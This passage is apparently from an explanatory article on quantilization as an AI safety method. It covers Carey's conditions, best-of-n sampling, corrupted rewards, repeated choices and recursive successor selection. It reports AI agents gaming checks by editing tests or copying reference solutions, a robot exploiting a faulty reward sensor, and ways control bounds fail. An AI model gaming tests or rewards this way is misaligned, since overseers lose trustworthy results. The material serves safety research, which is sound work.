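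That failure was artificial. Accuracy did not clearly fall in any of the eight tests where a reward model was given the question. Gui and colleagues also examined public data with 32 answers per prompt and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. But 32 answers provide little information about the top 1%, from which a very selective quantilizer would choose.

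Whether accuracy eventually declines depends on the reward model's largest errors. If very large errors are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, and equally likely for good and bad answers, more samples keep helping. If large errors are more common, a very high score mostly reflects a very large error, and accuracy drifts back to the model's ordinary level. It can drop below that level if bad answers get more erratic scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly concludes that accuracy can fall even with normally distributed scores if the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

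Most of these tests involve a single answer to a question, while Carey's agents acted over many steps. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to his setting, because its agents propose several actions at each turn and a selector model picks one. A judge checked 2,300 passing attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. It found 17 cases, and best-of-n didn't significantly increase the rate. The theory alone doesn't rule out a large increase, because the limit on how much more likely best-of-n can make an action multiplies from turn to turn. With four proposals per turn, a sequence of actions over ten turns could become about a million times more likely.

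## Whether real tasks meet the conditions of the proofs

In his 2019 forum post, Carey called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far. He thought it had received little attention partly because researchers weren't sure what problem it solved that other methods didn't. He answered that question for an idealized task with his theorems, but he was much less sure how many real tasks resemble it.

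### Carey's four conditions

A quantilizer has the best guarantee only if the implicit reward has an upper limit. Carey thought such a limit was unrealistic for an AI system that acts on its own across a wide range of tasks. Such a system's actions can do enormous good or harm through long chains of consequences, so he put no limit on the implicit reward in either direction, which leaves exact imitation as the only policy with a guarantee.

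Carey took some consolation from this, since researchers could still build systems that imitate human reasoning. Brain emulation would run a detailed model of a human brain on a computer. Factored cognition would split a hard question into small ones that a person, or an imitation of a person, could answer. But he expected such systems to think faster than people without thinking any better.

Narrower tasks might suit a quantilizer. Carey gave four conditions for using one:

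1. It is enough to outperform the demonstrators by a small factor, 1/q.
2. People have put everything important into either the explicit reward or the demonstrations.
3. The system does not make enormous, unseen benefits rarer than they are in ordinary behaviour.
4. The explicit reward rises steeply enough to justify departing from imitation.

If the explicit reward is never negative, a quantilizer's average reward is at most 1/q times the demonstrators', and usually well below that. In the earlier ten-action example, the 0.3-quantilizer earns 1.6 times as much as the demonstrators, while the limit is about 3.3 times.

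Suppose people steer a robot by joystick and succeed in making coffee half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer based on their attempts should nearly always succeed if the successful attempts score highest. If people succeed only once in 1,000 attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds at most 10% of the time.

### Butterfly effects

Taylor had raised the problem of unseen benefits in 2015. Because of what she called butterfly effects, most ordinary actions might turn out to be very good or very bad, and a superintelligent system might be able to predict which. In ordinary behaviour, a large expected benefit would then cancel an equally large expected harm, but a quantilizer might keep most of the harm and lose the benefit. MIRI listed this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers when it announced her paper.

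Suppose each of the 1,000 trading plans from the earlier example also has distant effects. These effects gain 1,000 points for half of the plans and lose 1,000 for the other half, so they average zero for the traders. If the effects are unrelated to profit, they should average roughly zero for a 0.1-quantilizer too. But the 100 most profitable plans could all be among those that lose points, in which case the quantilizer would lose 1,000 points every time.

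The danger therefore depends on whether the explicit reward is related to the hidden effects, as it sometimes will be. For example, a score that counts patients seen per hour favours days without long conversations, but doctors sometimes catch rare diseases through those conversations. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks with few lasting effects. However, Carey particularly hoped to quantilize tasks that could be pivotal, which have lasting effects almost by definition.

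In his forum post, Carey left the question to experiments. He was more hopeful in the workshop paper, where he suggested that quantilizers might be useful in many cases that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as when the explicit reward is fairly close to the true one or when an optimizer would get stuck in a local optimum. We can't learn much about butterfly effects from his experiments, because nothing in a simulated pinball game has distant consequences.

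### When people respond to the score

A reader of the forum post proposed applying the idea to teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Any teacher can raise scores by teaching to the test, but this takes away from real learning. If a school pays a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, instead of paying more for each extra point, good teachers who care somewhat about real learning can teach properly because they expect to pass anyway, though bad teachers will still teach to the test.

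Carey replied that quantilization is more like hiring. The school picks a teacher at random from those above a threshold, which works best if the pool contains a fixed, finite amount of counterfeit performance. If the teachers respond to the threshold, that amount isn't guaranteed to stay finite, because they might all exploit the test as much as they can. The reader agreed that the pay scheme needed the extra assumption that teachers care about real performance.

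People who know how a designer will score their demonstrations, and who gain from a high score, may start gaming the score. Gaming then becomes common in the base distribution, and a quantilizer will make it more common still. Designers could avoid some of this by collecting the demonstrations before announcing how they will score them.

### Finding a safe base distribution

Taylor and colleagues saw finding a safe but useful base distribution as the main difficulty. Random actions can't supply one, and human demonstrations are a better starting point. A humanoid robot given random motor commands will almost always twitch on the floor, so *q* would have to be extremely small before the robot made any coffee. The 1/*q* bound on hidden harm would then be too loose to be useful.

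A very accurate model of a person may predict one action with near certainty, which leaves a quantilizer nothing to choose from. People's choices depend partly on what they happen to think of, so a designer might get a range of actions by varying such accidents and collecting the model's predictions. For example, the designer could list the options in a different order or suppose that the person had just thought of some random words. Some variations would make the choices worse, such as changing the room's temperature when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

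Designers can also make the task easier. They might ask for a single paperclip, give no credit for more, and supply steel, simple machinery and robot arms. Safe ways to succeed should then be fairly common, and the designers can be reasonably confident of this because they can work out how they would make the paperclip themselves. It is harder to be confident about a task that nobody knows how to do, but a system more capable than people would be most useful for such tasks.

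### Repeated choices

MIRI also warned that quantilizers do badly when they make many choices in a row. If an agent quantilizes two independent choices at *q* = 0.1, it can take a given pair of actions 100 times as often as people do.

Taylor illustrated this with a two-round game. In each round the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each round separately at *q* = 0.125 always names numbers above 0.875. It earns 1.875 on average, but it plays those pairs 64 times as often as the base distribution does. An agent that quantilizes the pair as a whole at the same *q* can name any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5. It earns about 1.67 on average, and it plays no pair more than eight times as often as the base distribution does.

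If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice, quantilizing the choices separately still multiplies it by at most 1/q. Taylor warned that this assumption can be dangerous. She imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution makes each equally likely. Another computer records every decision as a 0 or a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. A trader could spell out the code of a hostile AI this way. Each decision would be only twice as likely as under the base distribution, but random trading would practically never produce the whole sequence. Separate quantilizing wouldn't produce it either, so the example shows a problem with the assumption more than with the method.

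The usual reply is to treat a whole policy as one action, as Carey did in his experiments. The overuse of any policy then stays below 1/q however many choices it involves, but the optimization is weaker. If a designer accepts tenfold overuse across ten independent choices and divides it evenly, each choice gets a factor of about 1.26, which means keeping the top 79% of actions each time.

Quantilizing whole policies can still fail if the base distribution is poor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Their simplest quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward passes a threshold, and stays there. It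 has no demonstrations, so it gives each of those states the same probability.

Suppose a fraction *p* of states give false rewards, rewards run from 0 to 1, and good states are plentiful. (For instance, at least half the states must be worth at least 0.5.) If the agent sets its threshold at 1 − √p, its long-run average true reward falls short of the best possible by at most:

1 − (1 − √p)²

The shortfall is at most 0.06 when 0.1% of states have false rewards, but it could be as much as 0.53 when 10% do. Agents that maximize reward can lose nearly everything under the same conditions, even if they try to correct for the false rewards. Randomizing helps because the false rewards tend to be in the states a maximizer heads for, and it would achieve nothing if they were scattered at random.

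Most tasks don't let an agent stay in one good state, so it has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues point out that many high-scoring policies may all pass through the shower, in which case a random choice among them still leads to the same false reward. Their general agent chooses among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, but they define it "for theoretical purposes only", because it needs far too much data and computation. Basing the quantilizer on human demonstrations is a simpler defence, because the number of possible routes to the shower then doesn't matter. If people end up in the shower once in 10,000 runs, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 100.

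Kosoy's approach limits how often an agent visits each state. She models tasks with many steps as Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state can carry hidden harm, which adds up over time, with later steps counting for less. The agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest ratio between how often it visits a state and how often the demonstrators do. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proved that an algorithm can find an exactly optimal policy of this kind in polynomial time, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

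Her algorithm requires a complete model of the environment and of how often the demonstrators visit each state. The state must also include everything that affects hidden harm. In Taylor's trading example, that includes the entire record of past trades, which could take 2 to the power 1,000,000 different values. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would still take too long to run.

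### Optimizers with limited output

A more basic objection is that a quantilizer may differ little from an optimizer that can send only a short message. Suppose the base distribution consists of random plans written in some flexible code. A plan that takes *n* bits to write makes up about one in 2ⁿ of them, so a quantilizer with *q* = 1/2ⁿ does about as well as the best *n*-bit plan. Conversely, an optimizer can look through an agreed list of random plans and name the first one that a quantilizer would accept. The list must contain about 2ⁿ plans, so naming one takes about *n* bits. The two agents therefore perform equally well, to within a fixed number of bits. If limiting an AI's output isn't a satisfactory way to control it, quantilizing may not be either.

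This is a good argument against using random plans as the base distribution, but a much weaker one against using human demonstrations. With human demonstrations, a 0.25-quantilizer resembles an optimizer that sends two bits to select one of four randomly drawn human actions. That is best-of-*n* sampling with *n* = 4, so the limit on overuse still holds.

### Quantilizers that choose their successors

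Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, described several further problems in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020). He had hoped to use a quantilizer to choose an AI system that would supply the base distribution and scoring rule for choosing the next system, and so on. One problem was that the bound on risk gets worse with each round. If the first base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and *q* is 0.01, the bound is 1 in 10,000 after one round, 1 in 100 after two, and 100% after three, so it no longer limits the risk.

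Demski's possible answer is that each system might recognize catastrophes better than the last. If each round carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed twice the first round's. However, the systems themselves would estimate the risk, and a single bad estimate could be disastrous.

He also worried that randomness would make the systems' values drift. A poor scoring rule produces a poor system, which then supplies the next round's rule, and nothing in the process corrects the error. Many sets of values are also as coherent as the intended one. If systems with the wrong values make up a larger share of the base distribution than *q*, a quantilizer might choose only from those systems. Demski suggested sampling small changes to a system that is already good, so that designers would only have to assume that catastrophic changes are rare. They would still need a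 reliable measure of what counts as small, since a slightly altered system might prefer successors with very different values.

The compounding and the drift arise only when quantilizers choose their successors, but the comparison between *q* and the share of catastrophes also matters for single decisions, including the kind Carey analysed.

### Choosing q and training the agent

To estimate *k*, the average hidden loss in ordinary behaviour, designers might ask people to rate a sample of ordinary actions, keep those ratings out of the training data, and measure how far the explicit reward differs from them. If the average error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a 0.1-quantilizer's average error is at most 0.1. Designers can then choose the *q* with the best worst-case result, and lower it as the explicit reward improves.

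If designers measure reliability by something other than average error, a quantilizer isn't always the best strategy. It can be better to discard the highest-scoring actions as well, because the estimates for those actions are too noisy to trust.

Such tests provide little information about rare disasters. If people check 1,000 random actions and find no disaster, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A 0.01-quantilizer could then cause a disaster 30% of the time. Developers would also be tempted to lower *q* a little further than the tests justify, since each small step increases reward and adds only a little risk.

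Even with a suitable *q*, someone has to build the quantilizer. The topic page *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a 2026 discussion of risk-averse AI in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer was "an open problem".

Developers can avoid training by selecting among a language model's answers, but each decision takes at least 1/*q* samples, which requires a lot of compute when *q* is tiny or each sample is a long plan. They could also adapt the KL-penalized training used for chatbots. If every action in the top fraction *q* gets a reward of 0 and every other action gets a large negative reward, the best policy under the penalty is almost exactly a quantilizer. But when *q* is very small, the model will rarely produce one of the top actions early in training, so it will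 have almost no successes to learn from.
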